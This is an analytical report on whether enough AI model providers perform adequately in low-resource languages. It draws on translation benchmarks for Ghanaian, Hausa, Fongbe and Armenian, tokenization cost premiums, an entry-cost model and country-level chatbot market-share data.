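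According to Mukherjee and colleagues, no major provider publishes a full list of supported languages. A buyer who doesn't read the language could easily mistake a fluent wrong answer for a good one and overestimate how many models are usable. The buyer would discover the mistake only after the service was in use, or when trying to switch to a second model that had seemed adequate.

### Forty-three languages of Ghana

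The tests so far average over groups of languages in many countries. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on translation between English and 43 languages of one country, Ghana, using 200 Bible verses for each language. The final score is the average of two automatic measures, each running from 0 to 100. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that match a human translation, while chrF counts matching sequences of characters and so gives some credit for a word with the wrong ending.

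Gemini 2.5 Flash came first with 26.88, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 24.87 and GPT-4.1 with 23.20. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 20.87. The median score, that of the tenth of the 19 models, was 15.99. The paper's text gives the median as about 13.67, but that is the score of the thirteenth model in its ranking.

Several of the models share a provider, so the two counts differ at the lower thresholds.

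| Minimum average score | Models | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 10 |
| 15 | 10 | 8 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the minimum score by ten points appears to cut the number of possible suppliers for Ghana from eight to one. No one has established what score a translation service needs. BLEU and chrF can't determine this because they measure similarity to one reference translation, not whether a translation would mislead a reader. Moore and colleagues conclude that none of the models is reliable enough yet for translating Ghanaian languages at scale.

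Small differences in the table don't mean much. Claude misses the threshold of 25 by only 0.13 points, so rounding to the nearest whole number would add a second provider to that row. Two versions of Google's small Gemma 2 9B model differed by 2.1 points, slightly more than the gap between Gemini and Claude. The drop from eight providers at a threshold of 15 to three at 23 is much larger and harder to dismiss.

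An average over 43 languages also hides which ones a model can handle. The five best models' scores all varied widely between languages, and Moore and colleagues warn against assuming that a model with a good average will work in any particular language. Some of this variation is arithmetic, since a model that does badly everywhere has little room to vary. Siwu had the highest average across all 19 models, at 25.73, ahead of the much more widely spoken Twi at 21.82. Moore and colleagues suspect that the quality of the Bible translations affected the scores. Some models may also have seen the verses in training, which would inflate their scores and make those scores a poor guide to how they would translate a clinic's instructions.

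The study shows that the number of suppliers for Ghanaian languages drops quickly as the standard rises. It can't show that these languages have fewer suppliers than French, because it has no comparable scores for a high-resource language such as French.

### Hausa and Fongbe

Human ratings avoid some of these problems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) studied two West African languages, Hausa (58 million speakers) and Fongbe, also known as Fon (2.3 million). Three speakers of each language rated translations of 50 English sentences on a scale of 1 to 5.

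| Model | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.46 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.19 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.37 | 2.20 |

Adjovi and colleagues treat 3.0 as the minimum acceptable score. All three providers reach it in Hausa, but none does in Fongbe. OpenAI and Anthropic would also meet a stricter minimum of 4.0 in Hausa. Only Google reaches 2.0 in Fongbe, which might be enough for a buyer who needs drafts for a translator to rewrite.

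The models' ranking also reverses between languages. Gemini was the weakest of the three in Hausa but by far the best in Fongbe, where raters preferred it 99% of the time. A regional organisation that picked GPT-4o Mini for its Hausa would get almost worthless output in Fongbe. To use the best model for each language, it would need contracts with two providers. Uneven performance can therefore spread a region's demand across suppliers even while it limits the choice in each language.

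The sample is small, and the Fongbe raters rated their own writing ability at only 2.0 out of 5, because few schools teach written Fongbe. But GPT-4o Mini and Claude scored so low that stricter or more lenient raters would be unlikely to change the result.

Automatic measures would have produced a different count. The researchers also tested a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, but left it out of the human ratings because its output was so poor. Yet it scored highest in Fongbe on COMET, a measure that uses a neural network to predict human judgements. In Hausa, Claude scored higher than GPT-4o Mini on every automatic measure, but the human raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. A ministry that relied on automatic measures alone could easily choose the wrong model, or in Fongbe one that doesn't work.

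Classifications of whole languages cannot replace such tests. Azime and colleagues sort 58 African languages into 15 that are "fully ready", 10 that are "mostly ready" and 33 that are "emerging". They place almost all the remaining African languages, well over a thousand, in a group that still needs basic support. Hausa is in the first group and Fon in the third, which fits the human ratings, but the groups describe how suitable a language is for AI safety tests. The criteria include its number of speakers and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. Northern and Southern Sotho are both "fully ready", yet they also list Sotho among the languages in which GPT-4o often failed or switched to English.

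### Languages that still have a choice

Outside the smallest languages, several providers can still compete. Metric AI Lab's *ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) tests models on Armenian grammar, reading, translation, summaries and university exams. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.635, GPT-5.2 Pro 0.617, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.607, Grok 4 Fast 0.604 and Qwen 3.5 27B 0.577. If 0.55 counts as good enough, Armenian has at least five providers, and if the threshold is 0.60, it has at least four. Qwen 3.5 27B has open weights and can run on a single machine, so an Armenian company could keep its own copy.

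Metric AI Lab left out Claude 4.5 and 4.6 because they behaved unreliably during the tests, and the scores don't measure whether a model is good enough for a bank or a hospital. A buyer with little money may also have fewer practical options than the scores suggest, since running the tests cost $3.28 with Gemini and $160.20 with GPT-5.2 Pro, which came second.

The leading models' scores are even closer in larger languages. In the Japanese edition of the testing firm Artificial Analysis' multilingual benchmark, *多言語AIモデルベンチマーク*, the five best models score 94 or 95 in English and between 91 and 94 in Hindi. Both lists include models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the English edition, *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first in Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. But Gemini also leads in German, where buyers have plenty of alternatives, so first place alone is not a sign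 of dependence.

### Small systems that beat large ones

All these counts could be too low because they mostly cover general-purpose models. A specialised system does only one job, but it can do that job in languages where the large models fail.

Language identification is a good example. A helpline that receives messages in many languages must identify the language of each message before sending it to the right person or program. For *AFROSCOPE*, Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026) assembled sentences in 640 African languages and used them to train several existing small models. They then compared one of these with three commercial models on 100 sentences per language, using F1, a score that falls when a system misses sentences in a language or wrongly assigns sentences to it. The specialised model scored 97.7 out of 100, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4, GPT-5.4 mini 45.3 and Gemini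 Pro 36.4.

The specialised model had an advantage because its training and test sentences came from the same collection. Its best version scored 77.9 on human rights texts from outside that collection, in 117 languages. Kwon and colleagues did not test the commercial models on those texts, so the true lead may be smaller than 50 points. GlotLID, the older program that Mukherjee and colleagues used, also beat all three commercial models in the main test, with a score of 69.1. The largest providers are therefore not the only suppliers for this task, or the best ones.

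Translation is harder, and the results are mixed. In *The African Languages Lab*, Wang, Ajibola and colleagues (2025) collected text in 40 African languages and used it to train Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model from Meta, to translate from English. They compared the trained model with Google Translate in 22 languages, using a version of the chrF measure. In Twi, the small model scored 46.8 and Google Translate scored 31.5.

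Even in Twi, the outcome depends on the measure. The small model also won on BLEU and on the number of edits its translations would need. It tied on COMET and lost on both METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms, and a version of COMET designed for African languages. A translation that matches more of the expected characters may still convey less of the meaning, and no Twi speakers rated these translations.

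The small model had a higher chrF score than Google Translate in six of the 22 languages, including Yoruba and Sesotho. In Kinyarwanda it scored 24.7 against Google Translate's 70.3. In Fon, where the large models had also failed, training slightly lowered its score, from 10.6 to 9.5. Specialised training can therefore add a supplier in some languages, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest it is unlikely to help a language with as few good resources as Fon. They didn't compare the small model with a frontier model, so the results don't show that a 1-billion-parameter model can replace Gemini or Claude.

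The set of usable models for a whole service should include small models that the service can run itself, wherever they fit. A helpline could use its own copy of a small model to identify languages and send a large provider only the messages it cannot answer itself. It would still depend on that provider for the hardest part of the work, but during an outage it could still sort messages and pass urgent ones to staff.

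### Languages without a count

For most languages, nobody knows how many models are good enough to use. *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor* (Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to find out, a public scoreboard that covers up to 200 languages and automatically tests new models every day. Staff at Germany's development ministry and two other German institutions built it. Users can select a language and see how models rank in translation, topic classification, mathematics and question answering.

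Anyone could set a threshold there and count the models above it, but each model answers only ten questions per task in each language. If the threshold is eight correct answers, a model that gets 80% right in the long run will still miss it about 32% of the time, and a model that gets only 70% right will reach it about 38% of the time. A count based on one task could change from one run to the next even if no model had improved. Combining the tasks gives a steadier figure, but a model can have a good overall score and still be poor at the one task a buyer needs.

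Pomerenke and colleagues also used Google's translation software to produce questions for languages that had none, including mathematics problems in 73 languages. Such translations are likely to be worst in the languages where a buyer most needs the information. A buyer can use the scoreboard to decide which models to test further, but not as a substitute for testing them.

For some other languages, testing has barely begun. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a plan to measure translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola. It covers models from at least six providers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems. Until there are results, it is unclear how many of these models, if any, are adequate. A Namibian ministry would have to pay for its own tests or choose a model without knowing whether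 another could replace it.

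## Why do so few developers serve small languages well?

A model needs training text to work well in a small language, but that text may not exist, and the model's users there would bring in little revenue. Both problems are worse for a new developer than for an established one, because the established developer's model can already apply much of what it learned in English to the small language. The number of suppliers in a market depends largely on how many developers have such a model.

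### Scarce text and shared capacity

Some languages have even less text than Kinyarwanda. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) lists only 1.1 megabytes of Wikipedia text in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Many languages are missing from training altogether. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie et al., 2025) reviewed the documentation of multilingual models and found support for only 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. The true number is probably higher, because the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 did not publish clear lists of supported languages.

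All the languages in a model also share a fixed number of parameters. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), describes the "curse of multilinguality", in which performance in each language tends to fall as developers add more languages. The drop is largest for languages with little text or few relatives in the training data.

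Patterns a model learns in one language can also improve its performance in another, especially if the two have similar grammar or share a script. Adding related languages helps languages with little text but can slightly harm those with plenty. A developer whose customers mostly write in English therefore has a reason to stop adding languages. Regional models, which Stanford HAI describes as covering 10 to 20 languages, reduce competition for the model's capacity but have fewer languages to learn from.

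### How a tokenizer splits a sentence

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) illustrates the method with the text "she_shakes_shoes", which starts as 16 separate characters. The most common adjacent pair is *s* and *h*, so the algorithm joins them into a new token, *sh*, which leaves 13 pieces. It then joins the underscore to *sh*, and *e* to *s*, which leaves nine. To build a real vocabulary, the algorithm repeats this many thousands of times on a large collection of text.

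If that collection is mostly English, most of the new tokens will be pieces of English words. Many other scripts also start at a disadvantage because computers store an English letter as one byte, an Arabic letter as two and each sign of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, as three. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते has six signs and takes up 18 bytes, while "Hello" takes up five. A tokenizer that has learned no Hindi combinations may have to treat each byte as a separate token.

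OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, before and after the company changed its tokenizer.

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Ratio to English, old | Ratio to English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Researchers call this ratio the tokenization premium. The new tokenizer, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5, removed most of the premium in these 20 languages. But OpenAI chose the languages, and none is native to sub-Saharan Africa. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared the same two tokenizers on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that the premium for Amharic fell only from 10.0 to 6.8. In Microsoft's counts for Indian languages, Malayalam needed 79% fewer tokens with the new tokenizer,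 while Manipuri needed as many as before.

### What the extra tokens cost

GPT-4o's input price in May 2026 was $2.50 per million tokens, according to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026). At that price, sending OpenAI's greeting a million times would cost $60 in English and $112.50 in Telugu. With the old tokenizer, the Telugu version would have cost $397.50. Telugu replies also take longer, because a model writes one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, the greeting would take half a second in English and 0.9 seconds in Telugu, or 3.2 seconds with the old tokenizer.

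These differences become expensive in a large service. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) estimates the cost of an assistant that answers a million questions a month, with 1,000 words in each question and each answer. On GPT-5, at the prices Somide assumes, it would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure is too high because Somide compares tokens per word, and Amharic uses fewer words than English for the same content. Using Churchill and Skiena's premium of 5.9, which is based on whole sentences, the Amharic cost would be about $1.1 million.

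The premium also depends on the provider. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted tokens in translations of the same news articles. The table shows some of the premiums.

| Language | OpenAI | Google Gemma 3 | Meta Llama 3 | Alibaba Qwen3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
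| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

A buyer choosing a provider could ignore the tokenizer for Wolof, but not for Khmer. Mistral's tokenizer produces about six times as many tokens as Google's for Khmer text, so the same text would cost about six times as much at the same price per token.

Long tasks can widen the cost gap between languages further. Many agents send the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and Google doubles Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price once a request passes 200,000 tokens. In Serval's simulation, a French conversation reaches that limit at step 29 and an English one at step 41. Between those points, each French step costs 2.8 times as much as the same step in English.

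A premium only measures cost relative to English, so a low premium doesn't always mean a low bill. Claude's French premium is an unremarkable 1.45, but its tokenizer used 84,000 tokens for Serval's English articles, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. The same problem affects one of Câmara's main findings, that a Brazilian tokenizer called Tucano is cheaper than every global one for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South. Tucano needs 56% more tokens for English than for Portuguese, so its premiums may look low only because it handles English badly.

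A provider could charge the same for the same content in every language, but it would have to absorb the extra cost. Suppose it charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to run in English. In a language with a premium of 2, the same job costs $8, and at any premium above 2.5 the provider loses money. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) concludes that such pricing would give providers a reason not to serve the languages it was meant to protect.

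The evidence that extra tokens also make answers worse is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in 16 African languages and found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of its tests. Somide found no significant link for GPT-4o in 15 languages. Amharic had by far the most tokens per word but an average accuracy of 59%, while Wolof had few and scored 37%. Somide suggests that the model was trained on much more Amharic text than Wolof, which would matter more than how the tokenizer split the text.

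### How much of the gap developers could fix

Shani and colleagues conclude that most of the gap between languages comes from developers' choices rather than from some languages being harder to learn, although they don't give a percentage. Some of their best evidence concerns languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. Early studies found that models did worse in these languages, but most of the difference disappeared when later studies adjusted for how tokenizers split the words and how much content the models had trained on.

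Tokenizers are relatively easy to improve. Serval trained several on the same amount of text, varying only the French share. Raising that share from zero to 25% cut the premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from 25% to 75% reduced French token counts by only another 2.3% and increased English counts by 3.8%. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer that has the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's but needs fewer tokens in 161 of 204 languages.

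Developers can increase a language's share of the training text only if the text exists. Serval's smallest nonzero French share, 25% of 48 megabytes, was about ten times the size of the Tigrinya Wikipedia. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that the research they reviewed may under-represent truly low-resource languages. Developers' choices therefore probably explain more of the gap in Hindi than in Tigrinya, where someone would first have to collect or write the text.

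### Fixed costs and small audiences

Collecting text, hiring native speakers and testing a model cost about the same whether the language has 200,000 paying users or 20 million. Radio has similar fixed costs, since a station needs a studio and staff however few people listen. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, studied American radio, where Black and white listeners had sharply different tastes. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with the local Black population, but a larger white population had no effect or possibly reduced it. A small group therefore gets less variety even in a big city. The published version, Waldfogel (2003), covers 247 local markets.

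By the same logic, more English-speaking customers would not lead anyone to build a better Lao model. This is not necessarily a market failure, since a third Lao model might cost more to build than it would be worth to its users. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* points out that less variety for a minority does not by itself show that the market is biased against it. Waldfogel also expected satellite and internet technology to help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours', and a model can likewise serve Lao speakers in every country.

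Even in English, where revenue is enormous, the most capable models come from only a few companies, and fixed costs can't explain why. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) offers an explanation for industries in which firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. As the market grows, the leading firms spend more to attract customers and new firms have to match them, so the number of firms may stay small however large the market becomes. Robinson and Chiang found support for most of the theory's predictions in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (1996). Minimum concentration was higher in industries with this kind of competition and fell more slowly as markets grew.

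Sutton's theory applies to the cost of training a frontier model, and Waldfogel's to the cost of adding a language to it. Together they predict few leading developers in any language, and even fewer in small languages unless adding a language is cheap.

### A simple model of entry

Suppose each developer must spend $2 million to serve a language well, and those that do share its revenue equally. Developers enter as long as each one's share covers that cost. Revenue of $10 million then supports five developers. Revenue of $5 million supports two, since three would earn only $1.67 million each, and revenue of $1.5 million supports none.

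Now suppose established developers can add the language for $0.4 million, because their models transfer most of the necessary skill from other languages. If they enter first, the results depend on how many there are.

| Revenue | All developers pay $2m | One established developer pays $0.4m, newcomers $2m | Five established developers pay $0.4m, newcomers $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 5 suppliers | 1 established, 4 new | 5 established |
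| $5m | 2 suppliers | 1 established, 1 new | 5 established |
| $1.5m | None | 1 established | 3 established |

Transfer helps established developers in every row. When there are five of them, newcomers stay out of even the $10 million market, because a sixth supplier would earn only $1.67 million. Yet buyers in the two smaller markets have more choice than before. They depend on a single supplier only if revenue is low and one developer has a large cost advantage.

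Tests have produced results similar to both outcomes. In Armenian, models from at least four providers scored similarly, while in Fongbe only Google's was of any use. Tokenizer comparisons also suggest that large developers can improve their support for a small language without making it a priority. For the same Amharic text, Somide counted 3.0 tokens per word with Google's Gemma 4 and 7.9 with BLOOM, an older model built to cover many languages. Somide attributes the difference mainly to Gemma's larger vocabulary and wide training data. BLOOM still did better on average in African languages that use the Latin alphabet.

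The model leaves out price competition, which would lower total revenue and so support fewer suppliers. It also leaves out donors and governments, which may pay for a language that no company would serve for profit. Finally, it assumes a single standard for serving a language well. Transfer might produce a chatbot good enough for casual use for $0.4 million, but a clinic would still need tests written and checked by people who speak the language, which transfer can't provide.

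### The cost of changing suppliers

An operator that has built a service on one model has usually written prompts for it, assembled tests in the local language and perhaps trained the model further on local examples. The operator can reuse the tests and examples to judge a replacement much faster, but may need to rewrite the prompts. A tuned model is the hardest to replace, because the operator has to repeat the training on a new base model. Câmara, who founded a company that builds its own models, argues that such training mostly changes style and format, leaving the base model's tokenizer, knowledge and licence in place.

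These costs matter more for small services. Suppose a rival provider is 10% cheaper, but having native-speaking experts test its model costs $60,000. A service that spends $1 million a year would recover that cost in about seven months, while one that spends $100,000 would need six years. Small services are therefore harder for a new provider to win as customers, even if its model is just as good.

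Token counts can be another obstacle. If a Khmer service's prompts and documents take up 20,000 tokens with Gemma 3's tokenizer, they would take up about 118,000 with Mistral's. That would leave little room for the conversation in a model that accepts 128,000 tokens.

### What could bring in more suppliers

Adapting an existing model is becoming cheaper. Churchill and Skiena add tokens to a finished model without retraining it. They find characters that the tokenizer breaks into several pieces, give each its own token and estimate how the model should represent it. In tests on 12 lower-resource languages, a small Llama model's internal values were often similar before and after the change, which is promising but doesn't guarantee equally good answers. Other attempts have had limited results. *Dictionaries to the Rescue* (2025) reduced token counts with new tokenizers, but performance improved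 in only some languages. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43.

Shared data also lowers costs. For *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), researchers took their non-English text from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages, and trained three small models in 19 hours on one Nvidia chip. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) extends machine translation to 1,600 languages and compares small starter datasets for languages such as Bambara and Wolof. But established developers can use public data too. In the $5 million market with five established suppliers, halving everyone's costs would still not bring in a newcomer, because a sixth supplier would earn $0.83 million and need $1 million.

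Open-weight models do more to help newcomers catch up, because anyone who downloads one gets the skills it transfers between languages. If that cut a newcomer's cost to $0.4 million, the newcomer could profitably enter the $5 million market, though it might pay more to run the model. Roy and colleagues found a Bengali premium of 1.56 for GPT-4o but about 4.5 for two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The problem is smaller with newer open-weight models. OpenAI's split text the same way GPT-5 does, and Gemma 3 has lower premiums than OpenAI's tokenizer in Hindi and Khmer.

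A Cambodian company that built its service on Gemma could set its own prices and keep running its copy if Google stopped selling access to Gemini. But it would start with Gemma's errors in Khmer, and so would any competitor that built on Gemma.

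## Are deployments in non-English markets concentrated on one or two providers?

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together receive most chatbot visits in almost every country with good data, including English-speaking countries such as Britain and Australia as well as Vietnam and Turkey. Developers use a wider mix of models, and nobody seems to have counted which models public services use. No public dataset appears to record which provider people use in each language, so it is still unclear whether speakers of smaller languages rely on fewer providers than English speakers do. National figures are the nearest substitute.

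### Chatbots, developers and public services

People often confuse three kinds of use: consumers using chatbots directly, developers paying to use models in their own products, and governments and charities running services on models the public may never hear of. Switching takes a consumer seconds but can take a hospital months, so the same market share can mean little dependence among consumers and a lot among public services.

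The best data cover consumers. In *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, the OECD's AI team uses web traffic to estimate how many people in 37 countries visit the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini websites. The average share of the population rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. Someone who visits all three sites counts once, which is right for measuring adoption but doesn't show market shares. None of the 37 countries is African, and Senegal was excluded for lack of data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) ranks 144 countries by their use of ChatGPT, but it covers one provider and only accounts that individuals manage.

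The main evidence on developers' use comes from surveys and records from marketplaces such as OpenRouter, and it can differ greatly from the consumer data. Ermut's *LLM Market Share* found that Chinese laboratories had 51% of one measure of developer use in November 2025 but only about 7% of web visits. The only evidence on public services comes from press reports, announcements and papers about single projects.

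### Why estimates of ChatGPT's share disagree

Published figures for ChatGPT's share of the worldwide market in 2026 range from under 50% to over 80%, mainly because they count different things. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) counts referrals, which are clicks on links from a chatbot to other websites. *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), by the marketing agency Momentic, uses estimates by the analytics company Similarweb of visits to seven chatbot websites. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives May figures from Sensor Tower, another analytics company, which counts the people who use each assistant through its app or website.

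| Source | What it counts | Period | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter | Referrals to other websites | April 2026 | 76.9% |
| Momentic (Similarweb data) | Visits to seven chatbot websites | October 2026 | 56.6% |
| Tech Newsday (Sensor Tower data) | Users of each app or website | May 2026 | 46.4% |

Suppose a student opens ChatGPT 12 times and Gemini 8 times in a month, and follows three links from ChatGPT but none from Gemini. ChatGPT has 60% of this student's visits and 100% of the referrals. Its share of users is 50%, because the student counts as one user of each chatbot.

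In Similarweb's data, ChatGPT's share is larger when measured by visits than by visitors. In September 2026, ChatGPT's website had 492.6 million visitors, who came 12 times each on average, while Gemini's had 313.1 million, who came 8.4 times. ChatGPT's share of visits that month was 57.4%. Its share was 47.8% when calculated by adding up the visitors to all seven sites, which is close to Sensor Tower's figure.

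Referrals are the least useful measure of the three. According to Momentic, Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT dropped from 80.48% in September to 51.58% in October, while ChatGPT's share of visits changed by less than a point. The links or the way they were recorded must have changed, because hundreds of millions of people did not switch chatbots in a month. News reports often treat referral figures as measures of use. ITC.ua's *ChatGPT dominates among AI chatbots* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 90% of sessions in Ukraine, and described Statcounter's data as traffic on AI services. A reader could easily conclude that Ukrainians used almost no other provider.

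Providers rank differently again by time spent in apps. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of time in assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower, although DeepSeek has only 3.5% of web visits.

### Concentration country by country

Momentic publishes each chatbot's share of visits in 18 countries for September 2026, and in the United States for October. To keep the comparison between countries fair, the table uses only these shares and one measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares.

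| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Two largest together | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 68.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 82.5% | 5,030 |
| Australia | 66.6% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 82.1% | 4,840 |
| Canada | 64.3% | 19.3% | 11.6% | 83.6% | 4,648 |
| United States | 62.9% | 16.5% | 14.8% | 79.4% | 4,458 |
| Brazil | 65.1% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 91.4% | 4,957 |
| Germany | 62.6% | 21.5% | 9.8% | 84.1% | 4,487 |
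| Japan | 55.6% | 35.5% | 6.3% | 91.1% | 4,394 |
| Turkey | 48.4% | 43.0% | 5.8% | 91.4% | 4,228 |
| Vietnam | 46.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% | 90.3% | 4,112 |
| Indonesia | 49.4% | 34.8% | 11.0% | 84.2% | 3,781 |
| Russia | 43.6% | 13.7% | 4.5% | 75.7% | 3,158 |

Every country is far above 1,800, the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. On this measure, the non-English markets are less concentrated than the English-speaking ones. The 12 countries in Momentic's data where most people speak a language other than English average 4,138, while the four English-speaking countries average 4,744. The 12-country average excludes India and the Philippines, where English is widespread, and China, where the data omit the largest assistants.

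By contrast, the combined share of the two largest providers is higher in all of those 12 countries except Russia than in any of the four English-speaking ones. The two measures differ because the index gives most weight to the leader. ChatGPT leads by much more in Britain than in Vietnam, where it and Gemini split the market almost evenly and leave very little for anyone else. A one-day failure of ChatGPT would affect a larger share of visits in Britain, but Vietnam would lose a larger share if both ChatGPT and Gemini became unavailable.

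These data are not enough to tell whether deployments in lower-resource languages are concentrated on one or two providers. They include no African country and none like Cambodia or Laos, and researchers at Microsoft class Indonesian, Vietnamese and Turkish as mid-resource languages. The data also exclude phone apps, local assistants and Meta AI, which people use inside apps such as WhatsApp. If Meta AI is popular in Indonesia, for example, the true shares of ChatGPT and Gemini there are lower than the data show.

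A provider's high share of consumer use can also fall quickly. ChatGPT's share of visits worldwide fell from 78.0% in July 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, mostly because Gemini and Claude grew while ChatGPT's traffic stayed flat. Many people evidently found it easy to start using another assistant.

### Where DeepSeek leads

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek dominates the market in some countries but is little used in others. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, while use in North America and Europe has stayed low.

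The exact shares are doubtful. Momentic reports that Doubao and other domestic assistants are larger than DeepSeek in China, which conflicts with Microsoft's 89% share for DeepSeek unless Microsoft counted only some of the products there. In Africa, two to four times a small share may still be small. Voronoi, in a post about African chatbot use, puts DeepSeek at 0.01% for February 2026, using Statcounter data. But Statcounter counts the visits chatbots send to other websites, so DeepSeek could have many African users and still score close to zero if it seldom sends them there.

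DeepSeek's spread has little to do with small languages. Cubans speak Spanish, yet Microsoft's estimate for Cuba is 49%, while Similarweb's data give DeepSeek 1.7% of visits in Spain and 2.6% in Mexico. The Similarweb figures are from a later date, but neither the date nor the change of source could plausibly explain such a large gap. Microsoft points to restrictions on American services in the countries where DeepSeek has spread and to the chatbot being free. In Africa, it also points to promotion by the Chinese telecom equipment company Huawei and integration with telecom services.

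DeepSeek makes the Russian market less concentrated. It has 32.1% of visits there, and Russia's concentration index is the lowest of the countries Momentic covers. If those visits had gone to ChatGPT, the index would be about 5,960, higher than Britain's. Restrictions on American companies can therefore give a country a second large provider or, if they are tight enough, make it dependent on a Chinese one.

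### Fewer users is not the same as fewer providers

For lower-resource languages, there is better evidence on how many people use AI at all. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Microsoft researchers Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tested whether language holds back adoption. They classed languages as high, middle or low resource, mainly by how much text is available online, and gave each country the class of its dominant language. They then compared Microsoft's estimates of AI use among working-age people in 147 countries. In 2025, 9.9% used AI in the low-resource-language countries, compared with 21.3% elsewhere.

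Most of that difference has other causes, such as poverty and poor internet access. Misra and colleagues adjusted for income per person, electricity, internet access and age, and gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group in these respects. These adjustments reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 2.1.

The paper describes this as a share of users about 20% lower "relative to their baseline", because 2.1 percentage points is about a fifth of the 10% who use AI in those countries. The model predicts that 12.1% would use AI without the language barrier, so actual use is about 17% below the predicted level. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 38% of the baseline, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. After the weighting, the comparison group provides only as much information as about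 21 countries.

Misra and colleagues also classified some countries oddly. They had GPT-5 extract each country's dominant language from the CIA's World Factbook. Benin came out as a high-resource-language country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one, although French is the official language of both. Most speakers of Fongbe, which GPT-4o Mini and Claude could barely translate, live in Benin. Random mistakes like these usually make an effect look smaller, so the true language effect could be larger than 2.1 points. The researchers' tests with other classification rules gave similar or larger effects.

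However, the study measures how many people use AI, not which providers they use. Its result would be the same whether the 10% who use AI in these countries all relied on ChatGPT or divided their use among five chatbots. The missing two percentage points are people who use no AI, so no provider could have locked them in. Evidence of lock-in would show people staying with a provider after its prices rose or its answers got worse, because nothing else worked in their language.

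A national index can also be misleading because it leaves out people who don't use chatbots. If people who speak only Khmer give up on chatbots, the remaining Cambodian users will disproportionately be those who can write in English, and the index could suggest a competitive market even if no model is usable in Khmer.

Better performance in Korean appears to have led more people in South Korea to use AI. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of working-age people using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest increase of any country, and ChatGPT grew quickly. Other changes may also have contributed, including a new government AI programme and a craze for turning photos into cartoons with ChatGPT.

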